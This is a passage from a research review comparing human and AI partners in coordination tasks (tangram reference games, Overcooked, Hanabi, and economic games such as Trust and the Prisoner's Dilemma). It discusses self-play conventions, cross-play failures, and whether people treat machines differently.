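AI pairs do not always succeed, either. In Zeng and colleagues' study, AI pairs became less accurate over four rounds with baskets, and in Wang and colleagues' game, the GPT-5 pairs failed more often as the game went on. In *Comparing Human & Machine Communication Patterns through a Tangram Game* (2025), pairs drawn from five models, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, stayed at 10% to 30% accuracy over six rounds, while human pairs improved from 78% to 96%.

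If shared biases come from a model's architecture and training data, as Jones and colleagues suggest, two different models should do worse together than two copies of the same model. Zeng and colleagues tested this in a few follow-up games. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro finished at 50% whichever was the director, compared with 77% for two copies of GPT-5.2. Paired with Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2 finished at 8% as director and 62% as matcher. These results fit the view, but each figure comes from one or two games. The games with Claude also began at 25% and 33%, so low that the models may have had some other problem with the task.

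### Different eyes or weak eyes

Neither of the GPT-5 experiments measured the partners' interpretive biases. Other studies come closer, and they show that people have a good deal in common. In *Idiosyncratic but not opaque*, Boyce, Prystawski and colleagues (2025) showed outsiders descriptions from the first and last rounds of tangram games. The outsiders picked the right figure out of twelve 62% of the time, compared with 8% by chance. They did better with descriptions that resembled those of other groups. So even a name that seems private to one group rests partly on associations that most people share, which gives a human stranger a head start in learning it.

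In *SceneGram*, Junker and Zarrieß (2025) asked people and four versions of LLaVA, an open model, what tangrams looked like. Fewer than 30% of the models' labels appeared among the labels people gave for the same item. For one figure, shown among plain patches of color, four of ten people said a crab and two said a bowl. The largest LLaVA gave ten answers, seven of them "house" and three "boat". Several of the smallest version's answers were shapes, such as a square and a diamond.

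People also differ a lot from each other, which weakens that result as support for the view. Junker and Zarrieß also compared both sets of labels with a larger collection, which has at least 50 descriptions of each figure. Between 34% and 40% of the people's labels appeared there, and between 34% and 55% of the models'. By this rough test, the models' labels were no more unusual than people's. But the models' labels were less varied, because the models gave the same answer again and again. A partner who can see a figure only as a house may be harder to negotiate with than one who first sees a crab but can also see a bowl.

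A simpler explanation is that models are bad at seeing tangrams. Bingham (2026), in *TRACE*, tested six models that score how well a picture fits a piece of text. Given a director's first message, they chose the right figure out of twelve between 15% and 39% of the time, while people managed 77% to 80%. The best model scored more than twice as high as the worst, so AI systems do not all see these figures the same way. In a larger set of tangrams, the same models also did slightly worse on the shapes that people find hard to name. A model with its own equally good way of seeing would have no particular reason to struggle with the same shapes as people. However, the correlation is weak, and because people wrote the descriptions, the hard shapes probably had worse ones.

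These are much simpler systems than GPT-5, but weak vision would account well for the pattern in the first block. Any pair that included GPT-5 started at about 55%, whether its partner was a person or a copy of itself, as we would expect if GPT-5 had trouble making out black silhouettes at the low reasoning setting that Jones and colleagues used. The copies could then have recovered by matching text to text, which the mixed pairs could not do. Wang and colleagues' GPT-5 pairs, with high reasoning and colored pieces, succeeded in 96% of their first 20 rounds. Their matchers could also ask questions, so the comparison isn't conclusive, but it suggests that GPT-5 can understand its own descriptions when the figures are easier to see.

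It is hard to tell from accuracy alone whether a model sees poorly or sees differently from people. Tan and colleagues compared which descriptions people and models got wrong. When both read the games in their original order, the correlation between their accuracies on individual descriptions was only 0.10 to 0.27, compared with 0.42 between two halves of the human group. The models therefore differed from people in which descriptions they got wrong, as well as in how many. But the models also saw the right answers to earlier rounds, while people learned only whether they had chosen correctly, and that may have changed which descriptions were hard.

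The basket experiment fits this view less well. People understood GPT-5.2's first descriptions of the baskets about as well as they understood each other's, so different ways of seeing the baskets evidently caused no great difficulty at first. Problems arose only in later rounds. Different ways of seeing may matter much less for pictures of real objects than for tangrams, which hardly look like anything until someone suggests a likeness.

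### Mixed pairs that did agree

People and models can settle on a shared vocabulary when neither has strong expectations about the words. In a reference game with an artificial language, human pairs, model pairs and mixed pairs all developed vocabularies that let them communicate reliably. The model pairs' languages differed subtly from the human pairs' languages, and those of the mixed pairs fell between the two but closer to the human ones.

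This shows that a mixed pair can agree on names. A weaker version of the view could still be true, because a made-up word has no associations for the partners to disagree about, unlike "ice skater", which brings a picture to mind, at least for a person.

In Poelitz and colleagues' puzzle task, people adapted to their AI partner by adopting its habit of referring to pieces by identifiers. Identifiers may have been easy to adopt because they don't require seeing a resemblance between a piece and something else. But the vocabulary that both partners used was small and shrank over the trials, so people were borrowing a labeling scheme more than building a shared language.

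*Ad hoc conventions generalize to new referents* (Ji, Bergey and colleagues, 2025) offers a way to measure what Jones and colleagues could only infer. In its experiment, 302 people first described 20 tangrams alone. They then played a reference game in pairs with ten other figures, some resembling the first set, and finally described the original 20 again for their partner. Partners' descriptions of the tangrams that resembled figures from the game had become more alike, although they had never discussed those tangrams together. The change was small, at 0.03 on a scale where identical descriptions score 1, but it suggests that people who agree on a name also come to see things slightly more alike.

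The same design would work with a person and a model. The descriptions they wrote before the game would show how differently they saw the figures. If the view is right, the pairs whose descriptions differed most should do worst, and people who describe tangrams geometrically should do better with GPT-5 than people who describe them as skaters and dancers. Mixed pairs should also do about as well as human pairs on figures that both partners already describe in the same way. If they still did badly on those, something other than how they saw the figures would have to explain it.

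## The view that AI partners have practised with the wrong partners

Many game-playing agents learn a cooperative game without playing with people. In self-play, an agent plays many games with a copy of itself, and a learning algorithm makes the moves that earned points more likely in later games. Some researchers think mixed pairs do badly because an agent trained this way learns habits that suit its copies but that no person shares. If so, the agent needs different practice, and grounding and a more human way of seeing the task matter little.

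This explanation comes from work on agents that learn a single game from scratch. It applies less directly to language models, which learn mostly from text that people wrote. But games are useful for testing the explanation, because researchers can change an agent's practice partners while keeping everything else the same.

### How self-play produces private conventions

Self-play has produced agents that play Go and StarCraft at least as well as human experts. In *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019) explain why the same method can fail when players have to cooperate. In a competitive game, an agent can prepare for the best possible opponent, and a person who plays worse than that only helps it. In one of their examples, the agent chooses a branch that guarantees it 3 points and gets 7 when the person makes a mistake. In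 a cooperative game, the agent prepares for a partner who will also make the best move. In the cooperative example, it aims for an outcome worth 8 points to both players, but the person makes a different move and both get 1.

The person doesn't even have to make a mistake. Suppose that two cooks work in a kitchen with a ring-shaped corridor, too narrow for them to pass each other. They need to go round in the same direction, but clockwise is as good as counterclockwise. Self-play could settle the matter like this:

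1. At first, the agent and its copy move almost at random and often block each other.
2. In some games, both happen to go clockwise. They deliver more soup, and the algorithm makes clockwise moves a little more likely for both.
3. A cook who goes clockwise now meets a clockwise partner more often, so the habit pays even better and soon becomes fixed.
4. From then on, the agent hardly ever meets anyone coming the other way, and it gets no practice at giving way.
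5. Its score keeps rising, because its only partner has the same habit.

The copies end up sharing a convention, but because its direction was arbitrary, another run of the same training may produce the opposite one. Researchers check for this with cross-play, in which they pair agents from separate runs. *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators* (Chirra, Nakahashi and colleagues, 2026) uses for comparison published scores from Overcooked V2, a newer version of the cooking game. Self-play agents averaged between 145 and 195 points with their own copies, depending on the kitchen, and between −81 and 40 with agents from other runs. The agents differed only in the random starting point of their training, so a lack of skill can't explain the drop.

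### Overcooked with people

In the original version of Overcooked, two cooks put three onions in a pot, wait for the soup to cook, put it in a dish and serve it, as often as they can before time runs out. Each soup earns the pair 20 points. Carroll and colleagues recorded pairs of people in five kitchens, about 16 games in each, and trained a simple model to imitate them. They then trained some agents by self-play, some in a population of agents that played each other, and some with the imitation model as a partner.

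They first ran simulated tests, using a second imitation of a person made from recordings they had held back. The self-play and population agents did very well when paired with themselves and far worse with the imitated person. Some of that drop was unavoidable, because people are slower than trained agents. To estimate the best possible score with this partner, the researchers trained another agent with it. The self-play agents fell well short of that score, so the partner's weaknesses explain only part of the drop.

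In the test with real people, 60 participants each played all five kitchens with one kind of agent. The agents that had practised with an imitation of a person earned more than the self-play and population agents in three kitchens, and about as much as the better of those two in the other two kitchens. Overall, they did significantly better than the self-play agents (p = 0.01) and the population agents (p < 0.01). In some kitchens, they and their human partners outscored pairs of people.

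Everyone in this test had an AI partner, and only the agent's training differed, so a general distrust of machines could not have produced the result. Trouble with language could not have produced it either, because the cooks don't talk.

In one kitchen with two pots, the researchers found that the self-play agents used only the top one. They would wait for the person to deliver a soup from it while the person was filling the bottom one. In the ring-shaped kitchen, the self-play agents kept bumping into people until the people gave way. The agents that had practised with an imitation of a person could lead or follow. When they carried a plate to a finished soup, they kept to the shorter path, but when they carried onions, they tended to go whichever way the person was going.

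The advantage was smaller with real people than in simulation. Carroll and colleagues suspect this is because people learn to work around an agent's habits, which the model imitating them in simulation could not do. In a cramped kitchen, for instance, the self-play agents always carried soup to the counter by the same path, even when someone was in the way, and people learned to keep clear. An agent's private conventions do less harm when its partner can learn them, but the partner then has to do all the adapting.

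McDonald and Gonzalez (2026), in *CoGrid & the Multi-User Gymnasium*, repeated part of this work to demonstrate new software for online experiments. They rebuilt the cramped kitchen and trained an agent by self-play. The agent delivered about 7.5 dishes per episode when paired with a copy of itself. Then 23 people each played 20 episodes with the agent, and 18 pairs of people played 20 episodes together. The mixed pairs delivered substantially fewer dishes than the AI pairs and did not improve significantly, while the human pairs improved steadily.

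Over the 20 episodes, however, the people in the mixed pairs delivered a growing share of the dishes, though the total stayed the same. McDonald and Gonzalez think the agent could do most of the work alone, which hid whatever its partner was learning. The human pairs had to work out a shared strategy from scratch, so their learning showed in the score. The researchers present the experiment as a proof of concept. They recruited the two groups separately instead of assigning people at random, so the comparison between mixed and human pairs is rough.

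### Practice with human models and varied partners

Training with an imitated person depends on how good the imitation is, and Carroll and colleagues blamed poor imitations for the weaker results in two of their kitchens. Recording people is also expensive, and a new game needs new recordings. Most later researchers have therefore tried to create varied partners artificially. They train many self-play agents from different starting points, often keeping some half-trained versions to stand in for beginners, and then train a new agent with all of them. If some of its partners go clockwise and others counterclockwise, the new agent can't score well by assuming that every partner goes the same way.

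Sarkar, Shih and Sadigh (2023) ran an early test of this idea in *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration*. They built a set of deliberately different conventions and trained an agent to work with all of them. In the ring-shaped kitchen, it was the only one of their four agents to do better with 25 people than an expert human partner did (p = 0.045). The convention that ordinary self-play would have produced suited people in about half of the situations where the choice of convention mattered, so an agent that knew only that convention would have been wrong in the other half.

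Several teams ran tests with people in 2025 and 2026. *Automatic Curriculum Design for Zero-Shot Human-AI Coordination* (You, Ha and colleagues, 2025) varied the kitchen as well as the partner. Its agent trained on 6,000 generated kitchens with earlier versions of itself, and training kept returning to the combinations of kitchen and partner where it scored worst. In a test with 20 people in five new kitchens, the agent beat three others in all but the hardest kitchen. *Improving Human-AI Coordination through Online Adversarial Training and Generative Models* (Chaudhary, Liang and colleagues, 2025) tested training with computer-generated partners. Forty people each played six rounds, with a different agent every time. The team chose the two most complex kitchens so that there would be many possible strategies.

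*Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* (2026) trained an agent with varied, deliberately imperfect partners. The agent also coordinated well with 40 people in 60-second games, but scores with people were generally lower than scores between agents. The researchers attributed this to participants' differing experience with Overcooked.

*Adaptive Human–AI Coordination via Hierarchical Action Disentanglement* (Ahmad, Nakisa and Rastgoo, 2026) compared two agents trained with the same 16 partners, which differed in style and skill. Both agents could switch between several modes of play, but the paper's new agent also earned a reward during training for keeping the modes distinct. Of the 30 people recruited, 24 finished both sessions and played with each agent. Their average scores with the new agent were 30% to 75% higher, depending on the kitchen. Since both agents had the same practice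 partners, varied practice evidently isn't enough if the agent learns only one compromise style from it.

The largest of these tests, with 73 people, was in *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*. It bears on an objection that Carroll and colleagues had raised against their own result. An imitated person behaves more erratically than a self-play copy, so an agent that practises with one sees a wider range of situations, and that variety may have helped rather than the likeness to people. They doubted this because their population agents should have benefited in the same way and didn't. But they thought self-play might work if one agent had to learn many kitchens, because it would then need more general habits.

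The new results partly confirm this. The first test was a simple game in which two agents must meet at one of two goals. An agent trained by self-play with many goal positions could handle new positions, but when its partner was also new, it scored only about half as much as an agent that had practised with varied partners too. In Overcooked, self-play agents trained on many kitchens still developed different conventions. When they stood in the same corner of the ring with an onion, some went clockwise and others counterclockwise.

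The agent trained with both kinds of variety earned the highest average score with people. It had never trained in either of the two test kitchens, though four of the five other agents had. It also adjusted to its partner's skill. With a skilled AI partner, it dropped its onion in the nearest pot, but with a half-trained one, it more often walked to another pot where one more onion would complete a soup.

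These recent tests mostly compare one improved agent with another. They are good evidence that an agent's practice affects how well it works with people, but they don't measure how far the best agents still fall short of a human partner.

### High scores without cooperation

An agent can also earn a high score by doing the job alone. If better training mainly makes agents faster at cooking on their own, mixed pairs will score higher without coordinating any better.

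Biswas, Palod and colleagues (2025), in *Who is Helping Whom?*, tried to measure cooperation directly. They counted how often one player's action made possible an action by the other, as when one cook puts an onion on a counter and the other picks it up. An exchange counted as constructive if the item ended up in a served soup and the players weren't just passing it back and forth. They paired 36 students, five of them in a pilot, with agents trained by four leading methods that use varied practice partners. In one kitchen, neither cook could make a soup alone, while in a second kitchen either could, although passing onions across a counter was more efficient.

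The correlation between score and constructive exchanges was 0.81 in the kitchen that required cooperation, but only 0.19 in the one where it was optional. Playing with people, one of the agents, COLE, averaged 76 points and fewer than two constructive exchanges per game where cooperation was optional, compared with 57 points and about eleven exchanges where it was required.

People did try to cooperate when they didn't have to. In the kitchen where cooperation was optional, the agents failed to take up 70% to 98% of people's attempts, compared with 37% to 41% where it was necessary. These figures probably exaggerate how often the agents ignored people, because the researchers counted an attempt whenever someone left an item where the partner could use it, and a person may put down an onion just to free their hands. A simulated test avoids this problem by pairing each agent with a scripted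 partner that only put onions on the counter for the agent to cook. Two of the four agents never used one, and those pairs scored zero.

So it matters which kitchens researchers use. The test with 73 people used the ring-shaped kitchen and the same optional kitchen as Biswas and colleagues, and its highest scores may partly reflect an agent needing less help. Ahmad and colleagues included the kitchen where neither cook can finish alone, and the average score there rose from 20 to 35. That is better evidence of cooperation, though the increase is only from one soup per game to fewer than two. *Beyond Partner Diversity* (2026) uses only kitchens where its researchers judged that a high score requires working together.

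Biswas and colleagues also tried adding a reward for constructive exchanges during training. The agents learned to make more of these exchanges and earned about as many points as before, but the experiment was preliminary and had no human partners.

### Self-play with a different goal

All these studies tried to fix private conventions by changing the practice partners, but Chirra and colleagues changed the goal instead. They asked language models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, to write programs that play Overcooked V2. Each model had two hours to write, test and revise its program, and the game supplied only a copy of that program as a partner. However, the researchers told the models that the aim was to do well with partners that someone else had made independently.

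The programs hardly developed private conventions. In five of six kitchens, programs that GPT-6 Astra wrote in separate sessions scored within seven points as partners of what they scored with copies of themselves. In the sixth, the average fell from 214 to 177. Programs by different models also worked together. Claude Fable 5.1 wrote alternative partners to test its own programs against, much like the remedy of practising with varied partners.

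The researchers then told the models to maximize the score with a copy instead, and picked the programs that scored highest. The more capable models now scored higher with copies but lost more when paired with a program from another session. The model, tools and time limit were the same under both goals. This strongly supports the view's central claim that aiming for a high score with copies produces conventions that other partners don't share. It also shows that practice with copies does little harm when an agent has some other guide to what a stranger will do.

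The models here were probably guided by what they had learned from human text. Chirra and colleagues accept that this shared background may have helped. They doubt that the models simply remembered solutions, because GPT-6 Astra could not name any of the six kitchens and the programs also did well in two kitchens the researchers designed themselves. No people played with these programs, so it is still unknown whether habits that suit other programs would suit a human cook.

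### Hanabi and the convention gap

Conventions in the kitchen are mostly about who goes where, but in the card game Hanabi they can be about what a message means. Players see each other's cards but not their own. Together they build five stacks, one for each color, by playing cards in order from 1 to 5. A player can use a turn to give a hint by naming a color or number and pointing to every matching card in the partner's hand. The team loses a life when someone plays a card that doesn't fit, and the third such mistake ends the game.

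Hints are scarce, so good players give them extra meaning. *Improving Zero-Shot Coordination Performance Based on Policy Similarity* (2023) describes how self-play agents might do this. A hint of "blue" could come to mean "play your leftmost card", whatever its color. Copies of the agent would benefit from this code, but a person would consider only the blue cards. People also have their own codes. If your partner points to one of your cards when there is no other reason to mention it, you will probably take that as advice to play it. A mixed pair can therefore fail because each partner follows a convention that the other doesn't know.

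Fukushima, Xiong and Moradi Pari (2026), in *The Convention Gap*, found a way to detect this extra meaning. For every card that someone plays, they calculate the chance that it will fail, using only the literal content of the hints and the cards that the player can see. They then compare the predictions with what happened:

Convention gap = (p₁ + p₂ + … + p_N) / N − (y₁ + y₂ + … + y_N) / N

Here N is the number of cards played, p is the chance that a given play will fail based on the literal information alone, and y is 1 if it did fail and 0 if it didn't. The gap is the predicted failure rate minus the observed one, in percentage points. A positive gap means that players failed less often than predicted.

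In their worked example, a player knows from hints that a card is red or blue and numbered from 2 to 5. The red stack has reached 1 and the blue stack 3, so the card fits only if it is a red 2 or a blue 4. The deck has two copies of each 2, 3 and 4, and one of each 5. Besides the cards on the stacks, the player can see one red 2, one red 3, one red 4 and one blue 3 in the partner's hand and the discard pile. That leaves eight cards it could be: one red 2, one red 3, one red 4, one red 5, one blue 2, two blue 4s and one blue 5. Three of the eight would fit, so the literal chance of failure is 5/8, or 62.5%. If plays like this failed 20% of the time, the gap would be +42.5 points.

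The gap between the calculated risk and the actual failure rate is zero in the long run if the partner's hints tell you only what they literally say. Suppose your partner picks one of your cards at random and names its color. You learn which of your cards have that color, but the partner's choice of hint tells you nothing about which are safe to play. Every arrangement of the deck that fits what you have seen is still equally likely, so counting the unseen cards gives the true chance of failure. Whichever cards you choose to play, those with a 5/8 chance of failing will fail five times in eight on average. If the partner prefers to point at playable cards, the choice of hint is also evidence about which cards are playable, and the count no longer gives the true risk.

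The reasoning assumes a fair shuffle and a player with no other source of information, such as a chat window. A nonzero gap then means that the partner's choices revealed something extra. They may also have done so when the gap is zero, because a player who plays only cards that are certain to fit will have a gap of zero with any partner.

| | Cards played | Predicted to fail | Actually failed | Convention gap |
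|---|---|---|---|---|
| People with people | 9,017 | 31.4% | 5.3% | +26.2 points |
| People with AI partners | 15,472 | 39.1% | 22.7% | +16.4 points |
| AI systems with AI systems | 62,479 | 8.0% | 8.6% | −0.6 points |

People who played with each other took large risks, by the literal count, but rarely failed. Their games came from a website whose users publish a system of conventions, so the gap between risk and failure would probably be smaller among casual players. People who played with AI partners took slightly larger risks and failed about four times as often.

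The figure for AI pairs comes from games the researchers simulated with seven simple agents that follow fixed rules, and 82% of the cards these agents played were certain to fit. The simulations did not test whether trained agents or language models develop conventions.

### Three AI partners with different hints

The games between people and AI systems come from a 2017 experiment with 228 participants and three AI partners, which were also rule-based. One, called Outer, gives hints that tell its partner something new. Another, Intentional, chooses an action for the person to take and gives the hint most likely to produce it. The third, Full, does the same and also interprets the person's hints as signals to play or discard.

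| AI partner | Predicted to fail | Actually failed | Convention gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 38.5% | 14.4% | +24.1 points |
| Intentional | 37.9% | 17.6% | +20.2 points |
| Outer | 40.6% | 34.4% | +6.2 points |

People played all the cards in this table. They took about the same risks with each partner but failed roughly twice as often with Outer. The program chose the AI partner at random for each game, and the difference also appears among people who played with more than one partner. Among people who had played with both partners being compared, the gap was 16 points larger with Full than with Outer, and 19 points larger with Intentional than with Outer.

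Outer's hints ruled out slightly more possibilities across the whole hand than the other partners' hints did (39% against 36%). But only 44% of the cards Outer pointed to were playable, compared with 57% for Full and 59% for Intentional. When people played a card straight after a hint from Outer, the play failed 31% of the time, against about 8% with the others. People seem to have taken hints as recommendations, but Outer did not select its hints for that purpose.

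Another sign of this comes from cards that no hint had pointed to. By the literal count, 69% of these cards should have failed when people played with each other, but only 22% did. With AI partners, 72% should have failed and 84% did. People may have been reading signals into their AI partners' behavior that weren't there, although the gap alone can't prove it.

None of these three partners had learned by self-play, so the results don't show that practising with the wrong partners caused the problem. They support the more general claim that mixed pairs do worse when people misinterpret an AI partner's choices. Two participants supplied 53% of the human plays, so the evidence depends heavily on them. When Fukushima and colleagues gave every participant equal weight, the overall gap fell from +16.4 to +14.6 points, and the gaps for Full and Intentional were both still about 15 points above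 Outer's.

A larger gap does not necessarily mean better cooperation. On the cards Full played, the gap was +16.9 points, but 15% of those plays failed. Intentional and Outer had gaps of zero on their own plays because they almost never played an uncertain card, and their plays almost never failed. People scored highest with Intentional, not with the partner that had the largest gap.

### Off-Belief Learning

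In ordinary self-play, an agent learns what a hint means from how its copy uses hints, and the copy's usage is partly an accident of training. In *Off-Belief Learning*, Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2021) avoid this by training an agent to interpret past moves as if a fixed player had made them, whoever actually did. At the first level, that fixed player moves at random, so the agent can infer little from a hint of "blue" except that these cards are blue. At the second level, the agent interprets moves as if a first-level agent had made them. Because a first-level agent chooses its hints for a reason, the second-level agent can infer more from them. Each further level builds on the one below.

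Because every training run starts from the same literal meanings, separately trained agents should arrive at much the same conventions. First-level agents did nearly as well with partners from other runs as with copies of themselves. They also cooperated better with a model that imitates human players than any earlier method had.

AI pairs can have almost as large a gap as human pairs. Fukushima and colleagues measured the gap at five levels, with one trained agent per level. It rose from +1.6 points at the first level to +12.4, +16.9, +19.9 and +21.7 at the next four. The first-level agent played cards with an average literal risk of 8%, and 6% of them failed. The fifth-level agent played cards with an average literal risk of 24%, but only 2% failed.

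Agents from different levels can misunderstand each other, and the average may not show it. When a first-level agent moved first in games with a fifth-level partner, the average gap on its own plays was only +0.1 points. The gap was −19.5 points on cards that no hint had pointed to, but small positive gaps on the other cards canceled this out.

Good scores with separately trained agents of the same kind also don't show that agents have learned human conventions. Chirra and colleagues tested fourth-level agents from the original work with several partners, in games with a maximum score of 25. The agents averaged 23.8 with separately trained agents of the same kind and 19.7 with bots trained on records of human games. They averaged only 5.2 with a bot that follows conventions published by human players, although that bot scores 21.1 with a copy of itself.

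A program written by Claude Fable 5.1 averaged 14.9 with the same bot. When the researchers gave the model a written description of the conventions, its programs averaged 20.3. These programs still played worse with copies of themselves than trained agents did, so Chirra and colleagues combined the two methods by training an agent through self-play and also rewarding it for making the moves the program would have made. The agent scored about 24 with its copies, about 22 with the convention-following bot, and 21 to 22 with the bots trained on human games. Its scores with both kinds of bot were higher than those of any other agent they tested. This agent practised only with copies of itself, but the written conventions steered it toward habits that people use. Live players would be a harder test, since they sometimes forget their conventions or prefer others.

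## The view that people treat machines differently

People who know that their partner is a machine may trust it less, put in less effort or take advantage of it, even if it plays exactly as a person would. If so, some of the trouble in mixed pairs comes from the human partner. Unlike the other three explanations, this view predicts that cooperation will fall when the partner's label changes from "human" to "AI" but its behavior stays the same.

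Most of the evidence for such a machine penalty comes from economic games. These games suit the question because researchers can pay people for their choices and have a human and an AI partner make the same moves.

### Taking advantage of a cooperative machine

Someone might cooperate less with a machine for at least two reasons. They might expect it to be selfish and want to protect themselves, or expect it to cooperate and see a chance to profit. Karpus, Krüger and colleagues (2021) tried to separate these reasons in *Algorithm exploitation* by asking people to predict their partner's choice as well as make their own. Participants knew whether they were playing with a person or an AI, and the AI's choices imitated those of earlier human players.

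In the Trust game, the first player can stop at once, which gives both players 30 points, or let the second player decide. The second player can then give both players 70 points, or take 100 and leave the first player with nothing. As first players, people trusted an AI about as often as a person (78% and 74%). As second players, 75% rewarded a person's trust, but only 34% rewarded an AI's. The AI had already cooperated by the time the second players chose, so fear that it would be selfish can't explain the difference.

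The researchers found smaller drops in cooperation with AI in two games where both players choose at the same time. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, 49% cooperated with a person and 36% with an AI. In Chicken, which differs mainly in that both players get their worst outcome if both defect, the figures were 69% and 56%. People's predictions of whether their partner would cooperate did not differ significantly between human and AI partners in either game. Among those who expected their partner in the Prisoner's Dilemma to cooperate, 71% cooperated with a person and 54% with an AI.

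In the fourth game, Stag Hunt, players cannot gain by betraying a cooperative partner. Two players who cooperate get 100 points each, while a player who defects gets 50 whatever the other does. Here 86% cooperated with a person and 80% with an AI, but the difference was not significant. Karpus and colleagues conclude that people cooperate less with machines only when it is in their own interest.

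The exploitation was more blatant in the last game. The first player, either a person or an AI, took a risk for the participant's benefit and could gain no more than it could have had without the risk. The participant then chose between two stars for each player and four stars for themselves, with each star worth 50 cents. When the first player was a person, 43% of participants chose to share, compared with 22% when it was an AI. Participants who took everything also felt less guilty when the other player was an AI.

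It isn't obvious that participants who took the AI's points should have felt guilty. A program has no use for money, so they may reasonably have thought that they harmed nobody. When the researchers repeated the Trust game, they told half of the participants that the AI was earning money for an institution, and people still took advantage of it. But people may care less about an institution than about another player. Whether people exploit machines also seems to depend on where they live. *Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries* (2025) found that people in some cultures do not exploit them in this way.

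### ChatGPT acting for another person

In *Adverse reactions to the use of large language models in social interactions* (Dvorak, Stumpf and colleagues, 2025), a January 2023 version of ChatGPT made decisions on behalf of a real participant, who kept the points it earned. The main experiment had 2,905 participants, who played each game once, with no feedback. Most of them made two choices in each role, one in case the other player decided for themselves and one in case ChatGPT decided for that player.

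| Share who cooperated, trusted or coordinated | Karpus and colleagues: with a person | With an AI | Dvorak and colleagues: with a person | With ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust game, first player | 74% | 78% | 74% | 62% |
| Trust game, second player | 75% | 34% | Returned 2.55 of 6 | Returned 2.35 of 6 |
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 49% | 36% | 56% | 49% |
| Chicken | 69% | 56% | – | – |
| Stag Hunt | 86% | 80% | 76% | 70% |
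| Choosing the same planet | – | – | 69% | 60% |

In the Trust game, second players returned an average of 2.35 of a possible 6 units to the person behind ChatGPT, only slightly less than the 2.55 they returned when a person had trusted them. The two Trust games differ too much for a direct comparison, but much of the exploitation that Karpus and colleagues found seems to depend on there being no human victim.

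However, people now trusted the AI less when they played first, and afterward said they considered it less trustworthy and less cooperative than people. In Karpus and colleagues' experiments, participants had expected the same from AI and people. So the machine penalty may have more than one cause.

In the Stag Hunt, cooperation fell by about six points in both experiments, but the drop was statistically significant only in Dvorak and colleagues' experiment, because it had far more participants. The smaller experiment therefore doesn't rule out that people cooperate slightly less with machines even when they gain nothing by doing so.

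The planet game supports the same conclusion. Each player chose one of Mercury, Venus, Earth, Mars and Saturn, and both earned more if they chose the same one. Their interests were identical, so the only problem was to guess what the other would choose. When facing a person, 69% of players picked the most popular planet, compared with 60% when facing ChatGPT. They were right to be less sure, because ChatGPT rarely picked that planet. A drop like this is a reasonable response to a partner that is hard to predict, and it would be misleading to call it prejudice against machines.

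The design may also exaggerate the drop, because people who have to give one answer for a person and another for ChatGPT, side by side, may feel they should make them different. Dvorak and colleagues avoided this in a third of their conditions, where participants gave a single answer without knowing whether the other player had handed the decision to ChatGPT. Players handed it over in 41% of cases. Participants expected this to be common but still behaved just as they did toward a person, so people seem to treat a partner as human when they are unsure.

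### Less effort to repair misunderstandings

A label can also affect how much effort people put into a conversation. Corti and Gillespie (2016), in *Co-constructing intersubjectivity with artificial conversational agents*, had people talk with Cleverbot, a chatbot that predates large language models. Some participants read its replies on a screen, while others heard them from a woman sitting opposite, who repeated them as they came through a hidden earpiece. The researchers call this combination of a human body and a machine's words an echoborg.

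In *Developing the cyranoid method of mediated interpersonal communication*, Corti (2015) describes an experiment with 108 participants in ten-minute conversations. Participants spoke aloud while a researcher in the next room typed their words into the chatbot Cleverbot. The researchers told half of each group beforehand that a chatbot would supply the replies, and told the other half nothing. They looked for turns in which a participant signaled a misunderstanding, such as by asking "You took the subway?" after an odd remark about the subway.

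People made fewer of these repair attempts when they knew the words came from a chatbot, and also when they read the replies on a screen. The same program produced the replies in every condition, so its behavior can't explain the difference. This is the clearest evidence that just knowing a partner is a chatbot can weaken grounding.

The screen may partly have the same effect as the label, because people who saw a screen but were told nothing may have guessed that they were dealing with a machine. In an earlier chatbot experiment in the same thesis, most people who read the replies on a screen came to suspect a chatbot, but 17 of the 20 who met an echoborg suspected nothing.

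Cleverbot was poor at conversation, so the result is limited evidence about current models. People have little reason to ask a chatbot what it meant if they don't expect a sensible answer. They might well ask more often if they knew they were talking to a model that could explain itself, but the experiment would have to be repeated with such a model to find out.

### The same partner under two labels

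In *Human Alignment*, Cazalets, Janssens and colleagues (2025) varied both what the partner was and what participants were told about it. They used a cooperative word game in which two players try to write the same word. In each round, both players write a word and then see the two words at the same time. The game ends when the words match or after 16 rounds, and neither player may use a word that has already come up. In one game, a person began with "sunshine" and GPT-4o with "cellar". Their later words included "stairs", "basement", "dark" and "attic", and both wrote "door" in the seventh round.

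Each of the 20 participants was due to play 16 games, four in each of these conditions:

| Actual partner | Label shown | Games analyzed | Average rounds | Games won |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person | Human | 50 | 6.8 | 76% |
| Person | AI | 39 | 6.0 | 79% |
| GPT-4o | Human | 67 | 8.3 | 67% |
| GPT-4o | AI | 72 | 8.5 | 75% |

Successful games took an average of 6.4 rounds with a person and 8.4 with GPT-4o (p < 0.01). Whether the screen called the partner a person or an AI made no detectable difference, either with human partners (p = 0.27) or with GPT-4o (p = 0.64). If anything, pairs of people finished slightly sooner when the screen called the partner an AI.

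People's words were also less closely related to their partner's previous word when they played with GPT-4o than when they played with a person, and again the label had no detectable effect. Cazalets and colleagues suggest that the model moved toward people's words more readily than a person would, so people moved less toward its words. That is a sensible adjustment to how the partner plays, and participants could make it without knowing whether the partner was a person or a model.

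The experiment shows that the partner's behavior mattered more than its label in this game, but it could easily have missed a modest effect of the label. It had only 20 participants and 39 games in the smallest condition, and games by the same person are not independent.

*Bounded Normative Equivalence in Human-AI Cooperation* sets a tighter limit on how differently people treat machines, based on a study of 236 people. In each round of its public goods game, three people and a bot each had 100 tokens to keep or put into a common fund. The program multiplied the fund by 1.5 and divided it equally among the four, so a player who put in one token got 0.375 back, although the group as a whole gained. People gave 40 to 50 tokens at first and 30 to 40 by the end, a decline that is usual in such games.

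Groups gave 0.4 tokens less when the bot was labeled as an AI. The 90% confidence interval ran from 3.75 tokens less to 2.95 more, so the researchers could rule out a difference of more than 5 tokens in either direction. They chose that threshold after registering their plans, but the estimate is precise enough that the choice hardly matters. The result also held when they excluded the 44 people who doubted what they were told about their group.

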